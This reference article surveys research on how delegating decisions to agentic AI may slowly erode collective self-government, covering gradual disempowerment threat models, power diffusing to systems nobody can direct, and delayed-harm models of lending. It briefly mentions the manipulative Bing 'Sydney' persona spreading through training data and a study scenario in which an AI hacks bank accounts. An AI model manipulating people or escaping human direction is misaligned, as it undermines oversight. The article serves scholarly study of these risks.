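# Delayed and Systemic Effects of Autonomous Algorithms on Collective Decision-Making

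## What is meant by delayed and systemic effects on collective decisions

The delayed and systemic effects of autonomous algorithms are slow, society-wide changes in how well a community can deliberate and govern itself, caused by people handing more decisions to software that acts with little human direction. Deliberation means exchanging reasons before making a shared decision. Delegation means handing all or part of a decision to an algorithmic system, by explicit choice or by habit. The fear is that years of delegation in many offices and households will leave people less able to decide things together, and that nobody will notice until the change is hard to undo.

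Much of this concern comes from research on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in computing (FATE), which centres on the ACM FAccT conference. FATE researchers have documented harm from algorithms in health care, finance, policing and online recommendation, and many want the field to anticipate harm as well as react to it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), presented at the conference, responds to that call. It lists systemic and delayed harm among the expected effects of more agentic machine learning, along with collective disempowerment, the loss of a community's power to govern itself. The paper reports no new experiments or measurements, and its claims about the future rest on argument and earlier studies.

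### Four marks of an agentic system

Chan and colleagues draw no line between agents and everything else. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that raise it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal that people set for it without concrete instructions on how to get there.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human stepping in between.
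- Goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

One example is a literature review, a survey of existing research on a subject. A researcher with a search engine types the queries, picks which results to open, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies, takes notes and writes the review. A more agentic system produces the finished review from the topic alone.

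Underspecification accounts for most of the difference. The search engine needs a new instruction at every step, while the review system gets none after the first, and its user need not (and cannot) specify which papers are relevant. The two systems also differ sharply in planning. A search engine handles each query more or less independently, whereas the papers the review system finds early on guide its later searches, so a poor choice at the start affects everything after it. The difference in goal-directedness is subtler, because a search engine also optimises something, the relevance of one page of results. The review system uses individual searches as means to a larger goal, the complete review.

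The gap in directness of impact is smaller than it looks. The review system selects and writes without human help, but a person still reads the result before it affects anything outside the document. If the same reviews went straight into software that scores grant applications, their impact would be more direct, with hardly any change to the review system itself. How agentic a system is therefore depends partly on where people deploy it.

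Autonomy is a narrower idea than agency. Chan and colleagues follow the roboticist George Bekey, who defined it as the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. A welding robot on a car line easily meets this definition, but engineers typically fix its movements in advance, and its actions affect only the product in front of it. Chan and colleagues conclude that factory robots are autonomous but have no agency. Since they treat agency as a matter of degree, and the robot does weld without a human in between, it would be more consistent to say that it has hardly any.

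Casper and colleagues adopted all four marks in *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of deployed agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), preferred autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Staufer, Feng and colleagues drew on both accounts to set thresholds for the catalogue's next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), and narrowed 95 candidates to 30 products. Among other things, a product had to be able to use outside software reliably at least three times in pursuit of a goal without step-by-step instructions, and to write to a computer as well as read from it. Any such cut-off is a little arbitrary and falls well short of full independence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

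In 2023, Chan and colleagues wrote that systems of this kind had "not yet seen widespread public deployment", but this is no longer true. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots assistants to subscribers who pay $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as browsing the web, sending email and making purchases on their own initiative, within whatever accounts the user connects. In the examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot monitors apartment listings, detects an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, but starts a refund request only after the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases inside ChatGPT also need approval. Dots can therefore search and prepare unattended, but usually need a person's approval for financial transactions.

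Governments also use agents. *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month* (Robles, 2026) gives the vendor's figure that the US airport security agency's agent resolves 96% of inquiries without passing them to staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing cuts. The official wanted tools with minimal privileges to do the work and report back. At the same event, an adviser at the border agency spoke in favor of human involvement.

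Almost nothing on this list is a collective decision. If such tasks affect collective decisions at all, they do so by accumulation.

### Slow harm and widespread harm

Chan and colleagues define a systemic harm as one "pervasively embedded in society", so that it extends beyond the identifiable victims of one decision. A delayed harm appears well after its cause. A harm can have either property without the other. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), a review of 172 works on algorithmic harm, includes examples of each.

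Speech recognition can harm a whole section of society without delay. Shelby and colleagues cite research in which the word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, a gap that is present from the first time anyone uses the software. A flash crash, in which failing trading algorithms drag a market down within minutes, is also widespread and immediate, although "embedded" is an odd word for something that may end within hours. Harm can also be delayed and affect only one person. For example, a system's wrong guess about someone's sexuality can remain on record after the system is gone, be copied into another database and lead to discrimination years later.

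Damage to how a community makes decisions would be both slow and widespread, which makes evidence of it hard to find. If a system reaches everyone, there is no group without it for comparison, and an effect that takes ten years to appear could also be due to other changes during that time.

Chan and colleagues add that low-stakes systems can do this kind of damage, because actions that look trivial individually can be destructive and hard to fix in aggregate (they cite software that sets rents). To see how, suppose that each of *N* decisions has a small bias *b* in the same direction, plus random variation of size *σ*. If the variation is independent from case to case, much of it cancels and its total grows only as *σ*√*N*, while the total bias grows as *Nb*. If the bias is one hundredth of the variation, an inspector who looks at one decision, or even a hundred, cannot distinguish it from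 chance. After 10,000 decisions the total bias is as large as the total random variation, and after a million it is ten times as large.

Individual biases add up to a systemic effect only if they lean in the same direction. The unrelated prejudices of ten thousand clerks partly cancel out, but a single model used in ten thousand offices brings the same bias to all of them. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index run on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. They did not measure whether the agents share errors, but relying on so few model families makes this more likely.

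Small actions can also add up to a problem even when none of them is wrong. When people use AI to apply for benefits, lodge complaints or request official documents, each request may be reasonable, but together they can overwhelm the office that has to answer them. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) identifies 84 potential cases of this in 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts, which hear welfare disputes, attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Fees are quick to introduce, but they make public services harder to reach for people who cannot easily pay, even though no one sending requests chose that outcome.

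The evidence for flooding is only suggestive. The paper gives submission figures for 12 services, but it relies on statements by officials or secondary sources to link them to AI, and only some of the surges begin around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Schmitz and colleagues also expect government responses to stop most cases. Flooding shows how individually harmless actions can produce a joint effect, but it is a poor example of a permanent one.

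### Where collective self-government fits

Collective self-government is the capacity to decide together how to govern a community, whether a village, a state or humanity at large, and the continuing practice of doing so. Chan and colleagues, who call it collective self-governance, include both capacity and practice in their definition. The distinction matters because the practice can lapse while the formal powers remain. If a town keeps its council, elections and legal powers, but a system drafts the budget and the councillors approve it without reading it, the town has stopped arguing about money. A researcher who counted only elections and powers would find no change.

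Shelby and colleagues sort algorithmic harms into five types. Representational harms are stereotyped or demeaning portrayals of social groups. Allocative harms concern who gets jobs, loans, housing and benefits. Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some people. Interpersonal harms include lost privacy, lost control and technology-aided abuse. Societal harms include damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy and the environment.

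A loss of collective self-government belongs among the societal harms that Shelby and colleagues call "political and civic harms". These arise when people are "disenfranchised and deprived of appropriate political power and influence", a phrase they take from earlier work. Their description of societal harm also fits delayed and systemic effects, because people often feel such harm indirectly, it occurs downstream, and it need not come from any single incident.

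The match is imperfect because most of the examples under that heading are things that someone does to citizens, such as election interference, censorship, surveillance and wrongful arrest. The taxonomy has no separate entry for citizens who gradually stop deliberating, though it has one for the erosion of democracy in general. It also covers only what computing researchers had written about by July 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, and it does not show how common any of these harms are.

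### The dispute over the word "agentic"

Calling software an agent raises the question of who is responsible for what it does. Chan and colleagues insist that the label "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system". They compare the people behind a system to an employer, whom a court can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also look beyond individuals to the economic incentives and company cultures that drive developers. They use the label to counter the view that designers fully control what they build. A system that learns for itself how to reach a goal can behave in ways that nobody specified, which they distinguish from a bug.

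Critics think that attributing agency to AI does harm, whatever the intention. Daniel Leufer's *AI Myths* project includes "AI has agency" in its list. According to the Mozilla Foundation's summary, this myth overstates what the technology can do, diffuses accountability and masks the human labour behind the product. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) proposes the term "delegated human agency" instead, while *AI is not an agent*, a commentary from the Oxford Internet Institute, prefers to call AI a tool. The most radical criticism is in Timaite and Castelle's *Agents Without Agency*, which draws on sociology and anthropology to deny that agency is purely a property of an individual. On that view, it makes little sense to ask how much agency a model has.

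Chan and colleagues accept nearly all of Leufer's complaint but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who rule out in advance that software can have agency will never recognise when they are giving up their own to it. Staufer and colleagues are less comfortable using the vocabulary of agency, and concede in a footnote that words like "agentic" may mislead and obscure the social side of these systems.

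Both camps hold people responsible, so much of their disagreement is about vocabulary. Where people actually put the blame is an empirical question. Chan and colleagues cited a 2022 survey whose respondents tended to hold developers responsible rather than the robots. Newer experiments are less reassuring. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts to make money and rated the blame on a scale from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user scored 87 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI picked the method, the AI scored 74 and the user 50. In another version, participants also judged the developer highly causal, but including the developer reduced the user's share of responsibility without changing the AI's.

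Courts cannot hold software at fault, so jurors who blame it have to shift that blame elsewhere. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, and 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. In 27% to 73% of the affected judgments, depending on the method of calculation, part of the blame moved to the victim or the AI's user rather than all of it going to the company that had deployed the system.

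Neither experiment settles the dispute about the word, because neither varied what the system was called. Carro and Lagnado varied only what it did. People may well blame a system that picks its own methods even if everybody calls it a tool. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, warns of companies evading blame by pointing to their "agent" and says that controlled and long-term research on the effects of human-like framing is still needed.

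Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The measure completed its passage on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability, which is easier when the harm is slow, because a plaintiff would have to trace a loss spread across a whole society back to one company's decision years earlier.

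## Arguments that delegation weakens self-government

The case that delegation weakens self-government rests more on reasoning than on observed examples. Several writers have each supplied a part of it. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Delegation spreads because it is cheaper than human decision-making or gets better results.
2. No single delegation is large enough to alarm the party that makes it.
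3. Self-government needs public reasons as well as good outcomes.
4. Institutions answer to people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation.
5. Losses of influence reinforce one another and become hard to reverse.

The premises about public reasons and about dependence support separate objections, so a critic who refutes one must still answer the other. The first premise is that self-government needs public reasons, which would make rule by systems that nobody can explain a loss in itself, even when it treats people well. The second is that institutions serve people largely because those institutions depend on them, which would mean that such rule will sooner or later treat people badly.

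### Why delegation spreads

Chan and colleagues give two economic reasons for building more agentic systems. A more agentic system needs less human intervention, so it can do the same work for less money. It may also do the work better, because its designers have not specified the method, which leaves it free to search a wider range of solutions. Their example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and baffled onlookers with its 37th move in one game. The freedom that lets a system find such moves also makes its choices hard to follow.

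Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition also pushes companies to replace people with AI. A company can copy software for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also follow minimum wage and safety rules for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI. Once firms and workers expect software to take over a task, they stop investing in the skill, and the resulting shortage of skilled people increases the need for automation. Rulers may also prefer software to officials, who can take bribes, build a personal following or refuse an order on grounds of conscience.

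One objection is that many automated systems fail at their task, which should deter buyers. Chan and colleagues accept that failure is a barrier but think hype and investment outweigh it. This changes their premise, since delegation now spreads because buyers believe it is cheaper or better, whether or not it is. If the buyers are wrong, the result is worse for self-government, because the community gives up control and gets poor service in return. The objection has also weakened since 2023, as agents have moved into consumer subscriptions and government offices.

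Critics also say that such forecasts assume technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Chan and colleagues separate this criticism into two objections, that talk of inevitable progress excuses developers and discourages regulation, and that it neglects the social structures that shape any harm. They reply that anticipating harm does not require believing it is inevitable. A researcher can campaign to ban some uses of agentic systems and still study how to limit the damage if the campaign fails. They also say explicitly that ceding power to such systems would result from human decisions.

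This is a better defense of the research than of the forecast. If people are free to refuse, a forecast that they will not needs a reason. Kulveit and colleagues offer competition as the reason, citing the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argues that economic and military rivalry constrains the overall outcome even if each actor is free to hold out for a while.

But some institutions face more competitive pressure than others. A firm that refuses to automate may lose its customers, and an army that refuses may lose a war. A town council that keeps writing its own budget can't be put out of business by a rival, though taxpayers may object to the cost. States also compete with one another, but this affects defence and economic planning far more than local planning committees. The premise is therefore strongest for companies and armed forces, and weaker for the councils, courts and parliaments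 where much of self-government takes place.

### Why no single step causes alarm

A community can hand over power in one open decision, such as letting a system set its tax policy. Chan and colleagues think a community may also lose power gradually, as separate groups each find reasons to delegate a central function. The danger to the community may be real even if it looks too small for any one group to worry about.

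Public bodies can each have an incentive to automate even when doing so leaves all of them worse off. Suppose 1,000 of them can each save $100,000 a year by automating the way they handle public comments, and each automation does $1 million of harm through lost oversight, shared equally among all 1,000. A body that automates saves $100,000 and bears only $1,000 of the harm it causes, so it goes ahead. If they all do the same, each still saves $100,000 but now bears $1 million of harm. In reality nobody knows how to price lost oversight, so only the saving appears in the accounts, which makes the temptation to automate stronger.

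The premise assumes that alarm depends on the size of the step. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) points out that people respond to their interpretation of a situation rather than to the facts. His example is a bank run, in which depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing make it fail by withdrawing their money. With AI, whether the public thinks automation caused a company's layoffs may matter more than whether it did. If he is right, a small delegation can set off a large protest while a much larger delegation passes unnoticed.

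Someone other than the delegating party, such as a trade union, an auditor or a court, can also look at all 1,000 automations together. The premise describes what the people making each decision see, and it does not show that everyone else will miss the total.

### Why good results are not enough

The philosopher Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that a community could lose something by delegating decisions even if every decision turned out well. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Governing means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works, so a social media company governs when it polices speech on its platform.

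Lazar argues that governing power must meet three standards. First, it must serve justified ends. Second, those who hold it must follow proper procedure, with known rules, limits on what they may do, equal treatment of like cases, and some way for others to challenge them. Third, they must have the right to hold it. Lazar derives this right from democratic authorisation, so a wise and kind dictator may serve justified ends and still lack it.

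Lazar derives the publicity requirement from these standards. Under it, reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. People cannot hold an official to procedural rules if they cannot tell whether the official follows them.

The link to authority is based on a comparison with consent. Consent counts for little when people do not know what they are consenting to. Third parties must also be able to learn of it, and those who gave it must be able to withdraw it. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people picked, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. The stranger may be a constable, but nobody can check, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

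Chan and colleagues adopt Lazar's publicity requirement but state it more strongly than he does. They report him as arguing that a failure of publicity nullifies the moral effect of consent, whereas he writes that uninformed authorisation has doubtful moral effect. Lazar also writes that relying on opaque processes leaves a community less self-determining than it would otherwise be. He compares such a community to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. Someone who made the same choices and understood why they were right would be more self-determining.

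Lazar wants to know which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse the result, and who authorised whom to build and run it. Meeting the requirement does not mean explaining the billions of numbers inside a model, and the explanation can usually cover the decision system as a whole instead of every decision.

More agentic systems make even this modest demand harder to meet. An office can publish a benefits formula, but if a system works out its own method, the office may have little to publish except the goal. Chan and colleagues add that analyzing one decision will probably not explain a long series of them, because the reasons lie in the overall plan.

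The philosopher John Danaher raised a related worry about algocracy, or rule by algorithm, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He modelled it on David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by the wise, which holds that people are not obliged to accept the rule of others just because those others would govern better. Danaher argued that algorithms may likewise produce better decisions, but a procedure loses legitimacy if people can neither understand it nor take part in it. He considered two remedies, resisting such systems and finding ways for people to keep up with them, and doubted that either would succeed without sacrificing other things people value.

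Lazar thinks many people's preference for accurate decisions over explained ones depends on conditions that medicine meets and government often does not. He accepts an example he attributes to the philosopher Alex John London, in which most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors understand. In medicine, researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. But when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what that defendant would have done if released.

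Human decision-makers are opaque too, and their explanations may be stories they tell themselves afterwards. If so, human institutions already fail the publicity requirement, and they lose nothing by delegating. Lazar replies that an institution can explain a decision without knowing what its officials were thinking. It can show what procedure they followed, what evidence and reasons they gave, whether they treated similar cases the same way and whether they had the authority to decide.

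He adds that algorithmic systems could, in principle, meet the same demands, which narrows the argument considerably. An office that publishes its scoring rule and logs every decision may satisfy the publicity requirement better than a caseworker who goes by instinct. Delegation violates the requirement only when it makes decisions harder to explain than they were before, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

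### What delegation does inside institutions

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), by the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey, makes the much broader argument that AI systems damage civic institutions even when people use them exactly as designed. The paper defines an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as law or medicine, as distinct from the courts and hospitals that put them into practice. Its three charges concern expertise, decision-making and isolation.

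When one employee takes over from another, know-how passes between them and adapts to new circumstances. Replacing the departing employee with software ends this process. Hartzog and Silbey see no good outcome: when the system is right, the staff lose skill and standing, and when it is wrong, somebody has to find and repair the mistakes before they spread. Their evidence for lost skill includes a survey in which knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI, but such a survey cannot show that skills decay over years.

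Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI "short-circuits" decisions by removing the moments at which people reflect and object. When software decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, someone made the moral choice earlier, while designing it, and the patient sees only a higher bill. Staff who never apply the rule themselves have no occasion to question it or to make an exception. Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders in 1983 by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a false alarm. They argue that an AI system has nothing to lose and no motive to defy its superiors.

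They also argue that AI can isolate people, because dealing with difficult colleagues teaches people to manage disagreement and flattering, personalised software deprives them of that practice. They cite a study of "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it, in which 54% of recipients came to see the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. These figures measure reactions to bad work, so they are weak evidence that AI isolates people.

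Hartzog and Silbey say the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) will become a "textbook example" of institutional rot. They accuse it of ignoring human expertise and of using AI to combine federal data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. But DOGE acted fast, on political orders and in full public view. It shows how officials can use AI to override an institution on purpose, not how an institution can weaken unnoticed through many small delegations.

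Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, with open deliberation and a shared purpose (abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*). Real courts and universities fall well short of that. Paul Horwitz's Jotwell review of both papers quotes Perlman applying the point to legal advice. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the realistic alternative to imperfect AI help is often no help.

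Perlman is right about the baseline, and his point applies equally to the publicity requirement. But it does not fully answer Hartzog and Silbey, who are concerned with an institution's ability to adapt as well as its present performance. A legal aid office that uses AI might serve more clients this year but, ten years later, have nobody left who can tell when the system's advice is out of date. A fair comparison would follow that office and a similar one without AI over the whole ten years.

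Horwitz points out that trust in institutions and respect for their hierarchies were falling long before generative AI, and he thinks AI may be speeding up that decline. If so, a decline that follows the adoption of AI does not by itself show that AI caused it. He suggests that Perlman is proposing an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while Hartzog and Silbey treat the threat as so catastrophic and irreversible that it calls for precaution. The version of Hartzog and Silbey's article posted in June 2026 still calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

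### Why institutions need people

A government can ignore its citizens' arguments more easily than it can ignore their refusal to work, pay taxes or obey. Kulveit and colleagues write that people keep large institutions working in their interest both explicitly, through actions such as votes, strikes and boycotts, and implicitly, because the institutions need human labour and thought. They believe the implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it absent.

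Wages implicitly tie the economy to what people want. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US output and labour's share of output at about 60%, a share that has barely changed in over a century. People can buy what they want mainly because they earn money by working. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

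States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and for officials who interpret the law. The closest existing parallel to a state without that dependence is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenues instead of taxing its citizens. Such states can be less responsive to their citizens. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, Kulveit and colleagues think the need for an educated population helped push autocratic governments towards democracy.

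The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. Software that can create, spread and consume ideas would remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies would adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

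In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than before and elections continue, so the change need not look like a disaster. Politicians still make the formal decisions, but they ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. In the extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs in a wealthy economy that no longer runs for their benefit.

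The parallel with oil states is weaker than it looks. Norway draws large revenues from oil and remains a democracy, but it became one long before it found oil. Dependence on taxpayers may therefore matter more for winning representation than for keeping it. Pensioners also complicate the argument, because they supply little labour but politicians still court them for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues need to show that the explicit channels would fail once the implicit ones had gone, and they offer much less support for this than for the loss of economic leverage.

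Their premise also requires far more automation than Lazar's. It applies only once AI can replace people across most of the economy and the state, and the labour share, which has stayed near 60% for a century, shows no sign that this had begun when they wrote. Lazar's publicity requirement already applies to any opaque system that helps decide who gets bail or benefits.

### Where the power goes

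Chan and colleagues describe two routes to collective disempowerment. In one, power diffuses away from all humans without any person or group taking it. People hand important functions to systems and then find that they cannot direct those systems, because the right objective is hard to state and even a system trained on it may behave differently in new surroundings.

The other route concentrates power in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite", a loose circle of software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors who move easily between these roles. Chan and colleagues expect more agentic systems to strengthen this elite for two reasons. Making a system more agentic often means scaling it up, which favours large industrial laboratories. More capable systems can also take over work that software could not do before,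 such as running a business or setting national economic policy.

Lazar illustrates the concentration of power with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and that courts in several parts of the United States have used. Before such software existed, nobody could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts. The chief executive of the company behind COMPAS could do so by telling the engineers to adopt one definition of fairness instead of another. Hartzog and Silbey make a similar point, which they credit to the legal scholar Ari Waldman. They argue that AI moves judgement to an earlier stage, from people who know about a field such as health care to people who know about coding.

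If delegation has concentrated power, a community that wants it back has somebody to regulate, sue or vote against. But if power has diffused, citizens may win every vote and still find that nobody in office can make the system do what they voted for. Both can happen at once, as when a company owns a system, profits from it and decides who may use it, but cannot explain or predict what it does.

### Whether the losses reinforce one another

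Kulveit and colleagues doubt that damage in one part of society will meet resistance from another. A state can regulate a market and public opinion can restrain a state, but the influence one part has on another can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

Fixing a problem in one area can also create one in another. Suppose AI takes over most work and the government taxes the profits to support everyone. Incomes recover, but citizens who once financed the state now depend on it, which gives the state leverage over them and weakens their political position.

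In Jedlička's summary of Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risk, several moderately severe harms build up at the same time: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Together they weaken society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence that needs no such trigger and can happen while daily life goes on. People might disagree about whether this loss had happened at all, whereas a collapse would be obvious.

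Jedlička objects that both accounts include reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely, but omit counteracting feedback, in which a loss provokes people to resist it. He thinks losses are unlikely to accumulate smoothly because disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised revolt, as when the Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and American screenwriters' demands for rules on how AI is used.

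He can imagine two hostile blocs eventually forming, one of people whose living depends on AI and one of people it has displaced. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently.

The charge is slightly overstated when applied to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, redistribution, protest and revolution. They argue that each would backfire, be only a stopgap or lose its force, but they don't estimate how strong the resistance might be.

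The flood of AI-written requests to public offices shows how both sides could be right. If a government stops the flood by charging fees, that is counteracting feedback, but the cost to poorer citizens is the kind of shifted burden that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Protest counts as counteracting feedback only if it changes what people delegate, and Jedlička offers little evidence that it does. He concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI and that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also allows that the gradual scenarios might hold for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. He shows that anyone who forecasts steady decline has to explain why resistance would fail, but he does not show that it would succeed.

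He does identify one counteracting feedback that could start early. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, perhaps well before the technology arrives. Forecasts of disempowerment could contribute to this upheaval. If enough people believe the forecasts, they may act in time to prevent disempowerment.

Strikes and tax revolts work because employers and governments need the people who take part, and Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to remove that need. Workers who organise while companies still need them may therefore win lasting rules that they would have less power to demand later. Jedlička notes that many of those now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the workers whom earlier machines displaced. Neither he nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate how quickly resistance can form or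 how quickly its leverage would disappear.

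## Mathematical models of slow effects

Whether people can resist a loss of influence in time depends on how fast it happens and whether each loss leads to further loss. Modelers have to specify both, even if they have to guess the numbers, whereas verbal arguments leave them open.

### Why an effect can lag behind its cause

The following example is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers come from no data. Let *K* be a community's civic capacity, its members' ability to run their own affairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *h* be the share of decisions that people still make themselves. Each year a fraction *d* of the old capacity fades, as experienced people retire or forget, and that year's practice replaces it:

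*K*(*t*+1) = (1 − *d*)*K*(*t*) + *dh*

Suppose that *d* is 0.05, *K* starts at 1, and *h* drops at once from 1 to 0.6 because people hand 40% of their decisions to software. Capacity is then 0.98 after one year, 0.91 after five and 0.74 after twenty, and it continues to fall toward 0.6.

The delay arises because most of each year's capacity carries over from the year before. The gap between *K* and *h* shrinks by only 5% a year, so it takes 13 or 14 years to halve. In the first year, a 40% cut in practice lowers capacity by only 2%.

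Recovery is just as slow. If people took back all their decisions in year twenty, capacity would rise only to 0.80 in the next five years, though it would eventually recover. Even if they took none back, it would never fall below 0.6. Kulveit and colleagues fear a decline that never levels off, which requires feedback. Suppose people keep fewer decisions as their capacity shrinks, so that *h* is 0.6*K* instead of 0.6. Capacity then falls by 2% every year, towards zero. It is 0.98 after one year, the same as in the first case, and 0.90 after five, which is too close to the first case for most surveys to detect the difference. The two paths clearly separate only later, with capacity at 0.67 after twenty years instead of 0.74.

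### Loans that help today and hurt tomorrow

Within FATE research, models of delayed effects go back to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), which examined what happens to borrowers after a bank's lending decisions. Most earlier work on algorithmic fairness had tested decision rules on a snapshot of the population.

In their model, a borrower with credit score *x* repays with probability *ρ*(*x*). Repayment raises the score by *a* points and default lowers it by *b* points, so a loan changes the score on average by

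Δ(*x*) = *aρ*(*x*) − *b*(1 − *ρ*(*x*))

The change in a group's mean score is the average of its members' expected score changes, counting zero for anyone who doesn't get a loan. Liu and colleagues plot this change against the share of the group that gets loans, and call the result the outcome curve. The curve rises initially because the bank lends to its safest applicants first. It peaks when the next borrower's expected gain equals their expected loss, and then it falls. If the bank lends to enough risky borrowers, the group's mean score ends up lower than if nobody had borrowed, which Liu and colleagues call active harm.

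"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" applies its model to a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that a borrower's score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The paper also assumes that a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, so the bank breaks even when the chance of repayment is four fifths. The bank would turn away someone with a 70% chance of repaying, even though a loan would raise that person's score by 7.5 points on average. For a borrower with a 50% chance, a loan would lower the score by an average of 37.5 points.

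When it only maximises profit, this bank is too cautious to lower either group's mean score. That changes if it must lend to Black and white applicants at the same rate (demographic parity). Black applicants are the smaller group in the model and have lower scores. The cheapest way to comply is to keep most of the profitable lending to white applicants and approve many more risky loans to Black applicants, which lowers the Black group's mean score. Equality of opportunity, which requires equal lending rates only among people who would repay, did not lower that group's mean score. Demographic parity also did no harm when a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, because the bank then lent much less to everyone.

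An auditor who checked this bank on the day of its decisions would find equal approval rates, as the rule requires. The damage appears only when the borrowers' scores change. The model uses real credit scores, but the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions. Liu and colleagues modeled only one round of lending because over longer periods the wider economy might matter more than the bank's rule. They also assumed that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged, so the harm of being refused appears only as a growing gap between the groups.

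In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues simulated many rounds of bank lending, college admissions and the allocation of attention, such as where to send inspectors. They concluded that analysing a single step gives an incomplete picture of the long run. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) formulates the problem of training a classifier to be as accurate as possible while meeting limits on delayed harm. Such training requires a measure of what later happens to each person, which a lender may have but a town council probably does not.

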